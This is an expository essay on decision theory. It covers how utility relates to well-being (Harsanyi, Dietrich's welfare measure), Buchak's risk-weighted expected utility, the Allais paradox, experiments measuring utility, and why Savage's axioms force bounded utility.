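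Weymark objected that one of Broome's measurement-theoretic arguments relies on comparisons of strength of preference as well as the axioms. He argued that another, which the philosopher Mathias Risse also defended, gives no compelling ethical reason to treat utility as the measure of well-being.

Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, develops a different reply for prioritarians, who can accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. Imagine two patients for whom every year of life counts equally, even in gambles. A coin toss that gives one of them eighty years and the other none is slightly better for each than thirty-nine years for certain, because each can expect forty years on average. But we know that one of them will die if the coin is tossed. A prioritarian can think that thirty-nine years for both is better, and that it would be wrong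 to toss the coin merely because each patient's prospects favour it. If that is right, the scale for weighing one person's chances needn't be the scale for weighing people against each other, and Broome's argument loses its main support.

### Starting with a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen's objection on his own terms. They begin with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's well-being that doesn't depend on gambles, and who ranks sure outcomes by the total. The only link they assume between this measure and utility is that both give higher numbers to outcomes the person ranks higher. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's axioms and the weak Pareto condition that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the utilitarian is too.

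From this, together with some technical conditions, they prove that each person's well-being must agree with that person's utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. The idea is fairly simple. The utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of utilities has to give the same ranking. Now suppose that we take one unit of well-being from one person and give it to another. The total of well-being stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must stay the same as well. The donor's loss in weighted utility therefore equals the recipient's gain. This has to hold wherever on the scale the two people start, so every unit of well-being must add the same amount of utility. (The argument needs enough variety in the possible outcomes to make such transfers available.)

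Fleurbaey and Mongin can then apply Harsanyi's theorem again to anyone who satisfies its conditions, whether or not that person started as a utilitarian. Such a person must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, measured on the classical utilitarian's scale.

The proof is more interesting than just assuming that utility measures well-being, because none of its assumptions implies this on its own. But the crucial assumption is false of the hospital's patients as described. A utilitarian who adds up their years will rank eighty years for one above thirty for both, and Harsanyi's premises imply the opposite. The theorem doesn't settle whether this utilitarian should change the measure of well-being or drop one of the conditions on gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian would drop the conditions, and they say their aim is to answer Sen rather than to establish utilitarianism.

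Greaves objects to their starting point. If "well-being" had no determinate scale before decision theory, the utilitarian's independent measure doesn't refer to anything in particular, and the extra symbols in such theorems are "uninterpreted mathematics". A supporter could answer that the result holds for *any* scale a utilitarian might have in mind, so a utilitarian who accepts the conditions on gambles can't consistently use a scale that disagrees with utility.

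### A rival measure from the same evidence

Critics of Harsanyi have been vulnerable to the complaint that they had nothing to put in place of utility. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, supplies an alternative. He uses "welfare" for how well off someone is, and thinks that utility mixes it with something else, the person's attitude to risks *in welfare*. A utility curve that flattens as wealth rises may reflect diminishing welfare from extra money, caution about risking welfare, or both. Dietrich's aim is to separate these influences using only a ranking of gambles as evidence, together with three hypotheses about welfare:

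- *Constant attitude to risk in welfare*: if we raise the welfare of every possible outcome of a gamble by some amount, the sure level of welfare that is equally good rises by the same amount. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good as 1.4 for certain, an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4.
- *Full range*: there are possible situations at every level of welfare, however high or low.
- *Normalisation*: at some reference point, such as the poverty line, welfare is 0 and a small improvement adds welfare at a rate of 1.

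Bernoulli's hypothesis is the special case of the first condition in which people are neutral about risks in welfare. Dietrich defends the general condition by arguing that a person's attitude to possibly gaining or losing a unit of welfare is plausibly a stable trait of character, which doesn't depend on how well off the person is.

If U is the person's utility, with the same zero and unit at the reference point, the only measure of welfare that satisfies the three hypotheses is

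W = log(ρU + 1)/ρ.

The number ρ describes a person's attitude to risk in welfare. It is negative for someone who is cautious and positive for someone who likes risk. When it is zero, the formula reduces to W = U. The full-range hypothesis fixes the value of ρ. If utility has a ceiling but no floor, ρ is −1 divided by the ceiling. If it has a floor but no ceiling, ρ is −1 divided by the floor. If it has neither, ρ is zero.

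Suppose, for example, that a woman is indifferent between owning 15,000 ducats for certain and an even chance of owning 10,000 or 30,000. If we count wealth x in units of 10,000 ducats and take one unit as the reference point, the utility function U = 1 − 1/x fits this choice, and we can suppose it fits all her others. U has a ceiling of 1, so ρ is −1 and the formula gives W = log x.

| Wealth in ducats | Utility | Welfare on Dietrich's measure |
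|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 40,000 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 80,000 | 0.875 | 2.08 |

Each doubling of her wealth adds half as much utility as the one before, but the same amount of welfare. Her welfare therefore rises with the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli proposed. Bernoulli would have told her to maximise her average welfare, but she is more cautious than that. Dietrich's measure is logarithmic for everyone in a family of models that economists often use, in which each person's attitude to risking a given *proportion* of their wealth stays the same however wealthy they are. People in these models may differ greatly in how cautious they are without differing in the welfare they get from money.

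### What becomes of Harsanyi's theorem

With two people like her, we could give one 80,000 ducats and the other 10,000, or give each 20,000. The unequal distribution has more total welfare (2.08 against about 1.39), but the equal one has more total utility (1 against 0.875). A supporter of Harsanyi who maximises total utility will therefore choose the equal distribution, which is not the utilitarian choice on Dietrich's measure. If everyone is equally cautious about risks in welfare, adding up utilities gives extra weight to the worse off, which, as Dietrich remarks, makes Harsanyi a prioritarian.

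Someone who wants to maximise total *welfare* then has to decide how to evaluate gambles. They could maximise the expected total, which satisfies the axioms but can violate the Pareto condition. Both people in the example prefer 16,000 ducats for certain to an even chance of 10,000 or 30,000, yet the gamble has the higher expected welfare for each of them. They could instead find, for each person, a sure outcome as good as the gamble, and add up the welfare of those outcomes. This respects the Pareto condition but can violate the axioms.

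Dietrich proposes a compromise, "risk-impartial utilitarianism", in which society ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and adopts the average of its members' attitudes to risk. The resulting ranking satisfies the axioms. But unless people are neutral about risks in welfare, it isn't generally a weighted sum of their utilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem it sometimes violates the Pareto condition.

Dietrich has shown that someone who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis can still measure welfare from a ranking of gambles, but his measure may not be the right one. His formula uses the limits of a person's utility function, which depend on how she ranks gambles over extremely good or bad outcomes. Two people could agree about every gamble involving less than a million ducats, and the formula could still assign them different amounts of welfare from 20,000 because their utilities have different ceilings.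 If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, no measure of welfare satisfies all three hypotheses.

The hypotheses also have rivals that fit the same evidence. Suppose we require a constant attitude to risk in ratios of welfare instead of differences, and allow only positive levels of welfare. With the appropriate normalisation, welfare for the woman in the table is then x, her wealth. Each ducat adds as much welfare as the last, and she is even more cautious about risking welfare. Dietrich prefers his own version because he thinks a good measure should let us compare differences in welfare, and because a person with a stable character would have a constant attitude to gaining or losing a given amount of it. But this assumes that we already have some idea of when two gains in welfare are equal, and Greaves would ask where that idea comes from.

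### When the dispute is about more than words

Sometimes the dispute is only verbal. Suppose Sen and Harsanyi both accept the three premises, and so agree that thirty years for both patients is better than eighty years for one. They also agree about every other choice the hospital could face, and about which gambles are better for each patient. If they still disagree about whether to call the ranking "utilitarian" or "prioritarian", the answer doesn't affect what happens to the patients. In that case, Greaves's comparison with the packages and Harsanyi's complaint about camouflage both seem right.

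But someone who says that eighty years for one patient is better *because* it contains more well-being disagrees with Harsanyi about what to do, and has to reject either the Pareto condition for gambles or one of the axioms. The dispute is partly about whether those conditions are true, and a measure of well-being that didn't come from gambles would be a reason to doubt them. Greaves allows that if "well-being" clearly referred to, say, the number of steps of happiness, it would be a real question whether utility agreed with it, though she doesn't think it would be enormously important. It would become important if the number of steps gave us a reason to help one person and not another.

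The same question arises for the woman who refused the 60 per cent treatment. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is a definition, then refusing being better for her helps to determine how good the extra years are, so she can't use their goodness to criticise the refusal. If the hypothesis is a claim about an independent quantity, she can, provided she can compare years without using gambles, such as by comparing what each year would contain.

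## Whether caution about risk belongs in the utility function

People can turn down the same risky offer for different reasons. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrates this with Alice and Bob. Alice needs money for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys each extra dollar as much as the one before, but would rather be sure of getting some money than risk getting none.

Suppose two agents start with no money and are indifferent between £25 for certain and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays £50 on average, so both agents are cautious. An expected utility theorist has to explain their caution in the same way, by the shape of their utility functions. If having no money has a utility of 0, £25 must have half the utility of £100. The square root is one function that fits, because √25 is 5 and √100 is 10.

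More generally, anyone who maximises expected utility and would always rather have a gamble's average payoff than the gamble itself has a utility curve that flattens as money increases. (The technical word is "concave".) The converse also holds, so within the theory, being cautious about money and having a flattening utility curve for money are the same thing. The economist Menahem Yaari complained in 1987 that they are really "horses of different colors", in a passage quoted by Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*

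The theory can also classify a diminishing desire for more of a good as caution about risk. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he must be risk averse. The gambler answers that he has trained himself to be risk neutral, and that a second and third copy are of almost no use to him.

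### Buchak's rule

Buchak wants a theory that describes Bob correctly and counts him as rational. She calls her rule risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility rearranged. The agent starts with the utility of the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by its probability. Buchak lets agents decide for themselves how much a given chance of improvement should count, and the "risk function" r expresses this decision. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, but not necessarily in a straight line. Suppose Bob's utility is the number of pounds he has, and he squares probabilities, so that r(½) = ¼. He then values the gamble on £100 at 0 + ¼ × 100 = £25.

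When there are more than two outcomes, we start from the worst and work upwards. At each step we add the improvement on the previous outcome, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well:

u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃ or better) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Suppose Bob has equal chances of nothing, £36 and £100. He has a ⅔ chance of at least £36 and a ⅓ chance of £100. Squaring these chances gives the gamble a value of 0 + 4/9 × 36 + 1/9 × 64, or about £23.11. We get the same answer by giving the worst outcome a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best one 1/9, although all three are equally likely. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, thinks these weights often make the theory easier to understand. Every possible outcome has a positive weight, so improving any of them makes the gamble better. John Quiggin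 proposed the formula in 1982 to describe how people choose. Buchak claims that it can be rational to choose this way.

We can now compare Bob with Alice, if Alice maximises the expected square root of her money.

| Gamble | Average payoff | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | £50 | £25 | £25 |
| 10% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | £10 | £1 | £1 |
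| Even chance of £100 or £36 | £68 | £64 | £52 |
| Equal chances of £100, £36 or nothing | £45.33 | £28.44 | £23.11 |
| Even chance of £10,100 or £10,000 | £10,050 | £10,049.94 | £10,025 |

Alice and Bob agree on the value of any gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing. If the prize is £x and its chance is p, Alice's expected utility is p√x, which is the utility of £p²x, and Bob also values the gamble at £p²x. They disagree when a gamble guarantees them some money. For an even chance of £100 or £36, Alice's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, which is the utility of £64, while Bob values the gamble at 36 + ¼ × (100 − 36) = £52.

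Bob always values an even-odds gamble at a quarter of the way from the worse outcome to the better, however much he is sure to have. Alice's utility curve is nearly straight over any small range once she is rich, so at £10,000 she gives up only about 6 pence to avoid an even-odds gamble between outcomes £100 apart.

Real people are often cautious about small sums even when they are well off, which makes it hard to treat them all as Alices. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin calculated how hard it is. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth. Then her next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she already has. If her utility curve never bends upwards, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210, so after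 a hundred such steps, or $21,000, a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was.

According to Buchak's summary of Rabin's results, she must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Rabin also has a version that meets the objection that nobody is equally cautious at every level of wealth. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while she owns less than $350,000, then when she owns $340,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

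Alice avoids these conclusions because she will accept an even chance of losing £100 or gaining £110 once she owns more than about £550. Bob refuses that bet however rich he is, but he will accept an even chance of losing £1,000 or gaining more than £3,000. So people like Bob can refuse the small bet without being absurdly cautious about large sums, which they would have to be if their caution came from the utility curve.

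### Whether Bob's caution is a desire

Buchak thinks of decision theory as a theory of how to pursue one's ends. An agent has to judge how much she wants various things and how likely each action is to bring them about. Buchak thinks the agent must also decide how far to risk something worse for a chance of something better. Two people could want the same things equally strongly, hold the same beliefs, and still decide this differently. In a passage that Stefánsson and Bradley quote, Buchak writes that the risk function "corresponds neither to beliefs nor desires". We try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires, but she thinks neither is true of the risk function.

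This can be true only if utility means more than betting behaviour. Alice's bets differ from Bob's, so within the family of rules that Buchak considers, their preferences show which of them has the curved utility. But under another rule Alice could want every pound equally and be cautious only in how she averages over possible outcomes, as Bernoulli's poor man could. Their bets therefore don't justify attributing Alice's caution to what she wants and Bob's to how he pursues it.

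Buchak says that people who define utility by preferences can also use her theory. They can replace the usual axioms with weaker ones that Bob satisfies, and derive a definite utility function for him that reflects what he thinks of particular outcomes. For a formalist, however, u and r are then just two parts of one record of his preferences, and it makes no sense to ask whether r is really a desire.

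Stefánsson and Bradley think that the question makes sense and that caution about risk does belong in the utility function. Bob wants the world to be such that he holds £50 rather than a gamble with the same average payoff, and he tries to make it that way by refusing some bets and hedging others. By Buchak's own description, that is a desire. It is a desire for chances to be spread in one way rather than another, not for any particular sum of money.

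Buchak could answer that Bob wants only money and plays safe as a way of getting it, just as someone might take the slower road without caring about roads. But a driver who will pay to use the slower road seems to want something other than to arrive. Stefánsson and Bradley's view also easily explains a gambler who is neutral about risk in the casino but very careful with his health, since he can want chances of money and chances of health in different ways. Buchak's r depends only on probabilities, so it can't differ between money and health.

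Stefánsson and Bradley extend Jeffrey's theory, in which agents have desires about propositions, by adding propositions about chances, such as "there is a 50 per cent chance that I will get £100". The standard theory requires the desirability of that proposition to be exactly halfway between that of getting nothing and that of getting £100. They showed in 2015 that this amounts to requiring us not to care what chance an outcome had once we know whether it happened. They regard that as a claim about what is worth caring about, and they don't think consistency alone can establish it.

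Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also explains a preference that Buchak's can't. Suppose one coin is certainly fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but we have no idea which. People tend to be equally confident that each will land heads, yet they will pay more to bet on the fair one. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, a bet on the fair coin gives us a 50% chance of the prize. A bet on the trick coin gives us either a 100% chance or none, and its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those two chances. So the fair coin is the better bet if a 50% chance of the prize is more than half as desirable as the prize itself.

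But this causes trouble for Bob, for whom a half chance of £100 is worth only £25. The bet on the trick coin is worth the average of £100 and nothing to him, so he should be willing to pay £50 for it, twice what he would pay to bet on a fair coin. For him to prefer the fair coin and still value that bet at £25, a half chance of £100 must be worth more than half as much to him as £100 for certain, and so must £25 in cash. His desire for extra money then fades even faster than Alice's. Stefánsson and Bradley notice a similar problem when people care increasingly about extra chances, and they suggest that people value both extra money and extra chances less and less. Their theory allows for a pure dislike of risk, but it implies that someone who is cautious about fair coins and also prefers known odds must be cautious because of a fading desire for money.

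### Charging for risk in the outcomes

Richard Pettigrew replies to Buchak that standard expected utility theory can capture Bob's preferences if we count the risk Bob has run as part of what happens to him. One way to do this is to deduct from each prize the difference between the gamble's average payoff and what Bob would pay for it. For the gamble on £100 or nothing, we deduct £25, so the outcomes are worth 75 and −25, which average 25. For £100 or £36, we deduct £16, so the outcomes are worth 84 and 20, which average 52. With the outcomes valued this way, Bob maximises expected utility.

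The drawback is that £100 is worth 100 to Bob if he is given it, but 75 or 84 if he wins it, depending on the gamble. These figures would fairly describe someone who hates suspense, or who feels foolish for having gambled. But Bob may be just as pleased with £100 he has won as with £100 he was given. If so, the deduction for risk misdescribes how much he wants the outcomes, which is a reason to reject it on the substantive reading. To reject it, formalists must again rely on a rule about how finely outcomes may be described.

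In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak holds that the standard theory can't capture these preferences and that Bob is rational. She also replies to Rachael Briggs, who agrees with Pettigrew that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and argues that people like Bob lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions.

### Allais's choices

The most famous evidence that a utility function doesn't capture people's caution about risk comes from two pairs of gambles that Allais described in 1953. Stefánsson and Bradley present them as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

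| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose A over B, because the chances of winning are nearly the same (10 and 11 per cent) and A's prize is much larger. They also choose D over C, because D makes them millionaires for certain and C might leave them with nothing. But A differs from B exactly as C differs from D. The last column is the same within each pair, so by independence it shouldn't affect the choice.

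No utility function fits both choices. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, u₁ and u₅. Preferring A to B requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. Preferring D to C requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅. Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅, which contradicts the first inequality. The proof does not depend on why people make these choices.

Buchak's rule allows the pattern but doesn't guarantee it. It allows it because an increase in probability from 99 to 100 per cent can count for more than an increase from 10 to 11 per cent. Someone who squares chances will choose A over B if $5 million is worth more than 1.21 times as much to him as $1 million, and D over C if it is worth less than 2.99 times as much. Bob, who values every dollar equally, thinks it is worth five times as much, so he chooses A and C. Even with this risk function, Bob would choose as Allais expected only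 if, like Alice, he valued each extra dollar somewhat less as he got richer.

If utility is an independent quantity, $5 million has a definite utility for someone who chooses A and D, but her choices don't reveal it. She may be averaging badly, or she may be right not to average. A functionalist who looks for the nearest consistent preferences has to change one of the two choices, and needs something other than these gambles to decide which. If she keeps A, $5 million has more than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and if she keeps D, it has less than that.

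A formalist who accepts the usual axioms will say that an agent whose preferences violate them has no utility function. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that this is awkward for anyone who wants to use decision theory to give advice. An adviser who recommends an option because of its expected utility needs the client's utilities to exist before the client chooses. A formalist could instead adopt Buchak's weaker axioms and derive both a utility function and a risk function from the agent's preferences. The agent's utilities would then depend on which axioms we chose, which is acceptable if they are only notation.

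How common the pattern is also matters. The evidence is weaker than Buchak suggests when she writes that most people choose this way. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, reanalysed 81 earlier experiments of this form. In the 34 that used Allais's own probabilities, his pattern was more common than the reverse by about 17 percentage points. In the other 47, the reverse was more common by about 3 points.

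McGranaghan and colleagues then recruited 2,102 people online and mostly asked them to name sums instead of choosing between options, because people who occasionally choose by mistake can falsely appear to have Allais's preferences. One question was how large a prize must be for a 9 per cent chance of it to be as good as a 10 per cent chance of $27. Another was how large the prize must be for a gamble with a 9 per cent chance of it and a 90 per cent chance of $27 to be as good as $27 for certain. Someone who maximises expected utility names the same sum both times, while someone with Allais's preferences names a larger sum the second time.

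Across 20 combinations of probabilities, people on average chose as Allais expected when the numbers were close to his. When the larger prize was much less likely than the smaller one, they showed the reverse pattern. A risk function like Bob's, which rises more and more steeply, can produce Allais's pattern but never its reverse. So these results count against both expected utility theory and Bob's rule as descriptions of people in general, but not against Buchak's claim that an ideal agent *may* choose as Bob does.

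### Caution inside expected utility theory

Buchak's rule doesn't help with the woman who refused her doctor's treatment. All her preferences satisfy the axioms, including independence, which anyone who distorts probabilities as Bob does violates somewhere. Buchak's formula therefore gives her a straight risk function and still assigns forty years a utility of 0.9. If she is right that the second forty years would be worth as much to her as the first, she dislikes risk in a way that neither theory can separate from her desires.

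Alaoui and Penta argue that there is room for such a dislike within expected utility theory. They imagine a second good that could serve as a yardstick. For each sum of money m, we ask how much of this good the person would accept instead, with no risk involved, and call the amount f(m). The good must simply add its value to that of the money, and having more of it must not change how the person ranks gambles for money. From these conditions and the usual axioms, they prove that utility must be

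u(m) = g(f(m)),

where g(x) is either x itself or (1 − e^(−αx))/α, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Here f represents how much the person values money, and α represents the person's attitude to "pure risk", which is cautious if α is positive. This is also how Dietrich related utility to welfare, with α in place of −ρ and the equation solved for utility.

Alice's square-root utility therefore leaves open how much she wants money. If α is zero, £25 is worth half as much to her as £100. But for gambles with prizes of up to £100, α could also be 0.05, and £34 would then be worth half as much to her as £100. She would still sell an even chance of £100 or nothing for £25, but she would be accepting £9 less than £34 purely because she dislikes risk. Her choices would be the same in either case, and all would satisfy independence.

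We could use the yardstick to determine how much of her caution comes from desire, but it is an imaginary good. Alaoui and Penta suggest that a real good might be similar enough to use instead. Other researchers have asked people how strongly they prefer one sum of money to another.

### Measuring utility with and without gambles

*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) measured students' utility for money once from gambles and once from direct judgments. The researchers recruited 50 economics students in France and dropped three who gave erratic answers. They paid each student 150 francs, about $25, but the sums in the questions were hypothetical and much larger.

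To measure it from gambles, they looked for a sum t₁ that made these two options equally good:

- a one-third chance of t₁, otherwise 1,000 francs
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000 francs

The rise from 5,000 francs to t₁ exactly compensates for getting 1,000 instead of 2,000 in the other case. The next step was to replace 5,000 with t₁ and find a higher sum, t₂, that restored the balance. The rise from t₁ to t₂ makes up for the same loss at the same odds, so it must add the same amount of utility as the first rise.

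This method has the advantage that its steps are equal in utility even if the student distorts the probabilities, provided the distortion is one that Buchak's formula allows. The method would distinguish Alice from Bob. With the same figures in pounds, Bob would name sums £8,000 apart because he wants every pound equally, whereas Alice's first two steps would be about £4,400 and £5,800.

To measure utility without gambles, the experimenters told each student to consider the rise from 5,000 francs to t₁. They then asked what further sum would make the next rise feel just as large, and repeated the question from there. The students' average answers, in francs, were:

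| Equal steps above 5,000 | From gambles | From direct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The steps generally get longer in both columns, so by both measures the students wanted extra money less and less. None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant, and Abdellaoui and colleagues concluded that the two methods measure the same thing.

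The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first step is the same in both columns because the direct judgments started from the answer about gambles. After that, the judged sums are higher at every step, by 12 per cent at the last. The students' answers varied widely (the standard deviation of the last figure is over 14,000 francs in both columns), so a study of 47 people could easily miss a real difference. The experimenters also found no significant difference when they looked at students individually.

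They had better evidence that a standard way of deriving utilities from gambles goes wrong. They asked 34 of the students what certain sum would be as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their own sixth figure and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. By the expected utility rule, this sum must lie two-thirds of the way up the utility scale from 5,000 francs to the sixth figure, but in both columns of the table it lies between a third and a half of the way up.

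The discrepancy disappears if we assume that the students treated a two-thirds chance as if it were about 0.51, a figure Abdellaoui and colleagues took from earlier studies of prospect theory. For gambles like these, prospect theory uses the same formula as Buchak's theory. No correction was needed when the chance was one third, which earlier studies had found people treat as roughly one third. An earlier study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder, on time spent suffering from migraine, had also found that judgments with and without risk agreed after this kind of correction.

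On this evidence, ordinary people are partly like Alice and partly like Bob. If a utility function has to account for all their caution, it exaggerates how quickly their desire for more money falls as they get richer. But the correction is open to doubt, because McGranaghan and colleagues found patterns in people's choices that the usual versions of prospect theory can't produce.

The experiment can't show whether treating a two-thirds chance as a half is a mistake or a legitimate policy about risk, of the kind Buchak's theory would allow. Suppose an ideal agent wants money exactly as the average student does. If it is a mistake, she will average the utilities instead and, by the figures from gambles, will want about 18,000 francs, four of the six steps, for a gamble that the students would sell for 13,329. If it is legitimate, she may sell at the students' price. Still, a student who treats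 a one-third chance as a third but a two-thirds chance as a half doesn't seem to be following a considered policy. For a formalist, the students' feelings about money have no bearing on the ideal agent's utilities.

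## Whether an ideal agent's utility must have an upper limit

A utility curve can flatten and still rise without limit, as Bernoulli's logarithm does. This is why the logarithm gives the St. Petersburg game a finite expected utility but does not do so for every game of that kind. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that it is easy to design another gamble whose expected logarithmic utility is infinite. For example, the prizes could be 4, 16, 256, 65,536 ducats and so on, each the square of the one before, with the usual chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The logarithms of the prizes (to base 2) are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite because there are infinitely many prizes.

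The same trick works against any utility function without an upper limit, even if every outcome has finite utility. A utility function is bounded if it has both an upper and a lower limit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle whether an ideal agent's utility must be bounded, because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent can satisfy all four axioms and have unbounded utility. But the axioms don't apply to infinite gambles, so expected utility may not describe her preferences between them. For example, she can rank the gamble on squared prizes below a cup of tea without violating any axiom.

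Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, took seriously the reply that real gambles are always finite. If we round the length of a human life to the nearest second and assume that nobody lives to a thousand, the list of possibilities is finite. But he thought that refusing to use infinite sets would make decision theory needlessly hard, as it would geometry. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, add that questions with infinitely many possible answers are quite normal. Before you look out of the window, you don't have a finite list of everything you might see.

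### Savage's seventh postulate

Savage's first six axioms lead to the expected utility rule for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. To extend the rule, he added a seventh axiom, P7. Under P7, if an agent likes act A at least as much as every possible outcome of act B, she must like A at least as much as B. Likewise, if she likes every possible outcome of B at least as much as A, she must like B at least as much as A. Both requirements also apply when we consider only what happens if a particular event occurs.

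For example, if the traveller likes Bangkok at least as much as every city on a mystery ticket, she shouldn't prefer the mystery ticket to Bangkok. With finitely many cities, this already follows from the expected utility rule, because an average of utilities can't be higher than all of them. With infinitely many outcomes, finite utilities can have an infinite average, and P7 then conflicts with unbounded utility.

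To see the conflict, suppose that utility has no upper limit. There are then outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, which for simplicity we can treat as exact. Let G be the gamble that yields these outcomes with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In Savage's theory, every way of assigning outcomes to events is an option, so the agent must rank G.

1. *G is better than any outcome.* Take an outcome with a utility of 20. Cap G at its twentieth prize, so that the agent gets the twentieth prize whenever G would have given her a later one. The capped gamble has only twenty possible outcomes, so the ordinary rule applies, and its expected utility is 21. It is therefore better than the outcome worth 20. G is at least as good as the capped gamble, because the two differ only when G yields a later prize, and every later prize is better than the twentieth. (This step uses P7.) For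 an outcome with a higher utility, we cap G further along.
2. *A slightly improved G is also better than any outcome.* Let G⁺ be the same as G, except that its first prize has a utility of 4 instead of 2. The argument in step 1 applies to G⁺ too.
3. *The agent is indifferent between G and G⁺.* G is better than every outcome G⁺ can yield, so by P7 it is at least as good as G⁺. But G⁺ is better than every outcome G can yield, so it is also at least as good as G.
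4. *The agent prefers G⁺ to G.* G⁺ has a better first prize and is otherwise the same. Savage's version of independence, called the sure-thing principle, therefore requires her to prefer it.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the utility function of an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms has an upper limit. A symmetric argument shows that it also has a lower limit.

Savage didn't know this when he published the first edition in 1954. He wrote in a footnote to the second edition that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had discovered it "to my surprise". He had already thought it reasonable to suppose that utility is bounded, and he credited Cramer with the first argument for this. But he didn't make it an axiom because it would be awkward for statisticians, who often treat the loss from a wrong estimate as proportional to the square of the error. If the error can be arbitrarily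 large, so can the loss. Savage thought nobody really believed the formula for enormous errors, and advised handling such problems "cautiously".

### Paying to draw again

An agent who thinks G is better than all its prizes will behave strangely whether or not she accepts P7, so there is little reason to blame P7 merely because it is the least familiar of the axioms used.

Suppose she can have either of two tickets, A and B, for two copies of G that use separate coins. She has no reason to favour either and takes A. A's coin first lands heads on the fourth toss, so she wins an outcome with a utility of 16. B is still unplayed, and she prefers it to any outcome, even if having it means losing a unit of utility. She will therefore give up her prize and a unit of utility for B, as she would have done whatever she had won. So she ends up with B minus a unit of utility, although she could have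 chosen B at the start without losing anything.

Even if she foresees this, she can still lose. If someone offers to tell her what A has won and then sell her the swap for two units, she will pay one unit not to hear the result, because she knows that hearing it would lead her to buy. If she had listened and kept her prize, she would have been one unit better off however the coin landed. Russell and Isaacs describe similar cases involving an agent called Lin, who values every dollar equally.

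According to Russell and Isaacs, Lin's mistake is violating the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if we divide the possibilities into a list of events, which may be infinite, and one option is at least as good as another given each event, then it must be at least as good overall. Given any particular result for A, Lin prefers B, and given any particular result for B, she prefers A. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

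Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne deny that rationality always requires people to avoid such losses in infinite cases. One of their reasons is that when someone has infinitely many plans to choose from, every plan may be worse than some other. That doesn't excuse our agent, because she could have taken B at the start, and no other plan is sure to do better. Another reason is that she chooses sensibly at each moment and can't control what she will choose later. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would equally excuse people who violate independence in finite gambles.

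So anyone who accepts independence because violating it leads to foreseeable losses has much the same reason to accept the countable principle and reject preferences like Lin's. The argument is weaker against Buchak, who accepts that a rational agent will sometimes avoid free information.

### A ceiling on utility and a ceiling on value

If a utility function only represents an agent's choices, an upper limit on it is a fact about which chances she will take. Suppose her present situation has a utility of 0, a day at the seaside has a utility of 1, and her utility has an upper limit of 1,000 that no outcome reaches. She then prefers the day at the seaside to a gamble that gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of any outcome, however good, and otherwise leaves her as she is. For every outcome there can still be a better one, because the utilities could be 500, 750, 875 and so on, each halving the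 remaining distance to the limit.

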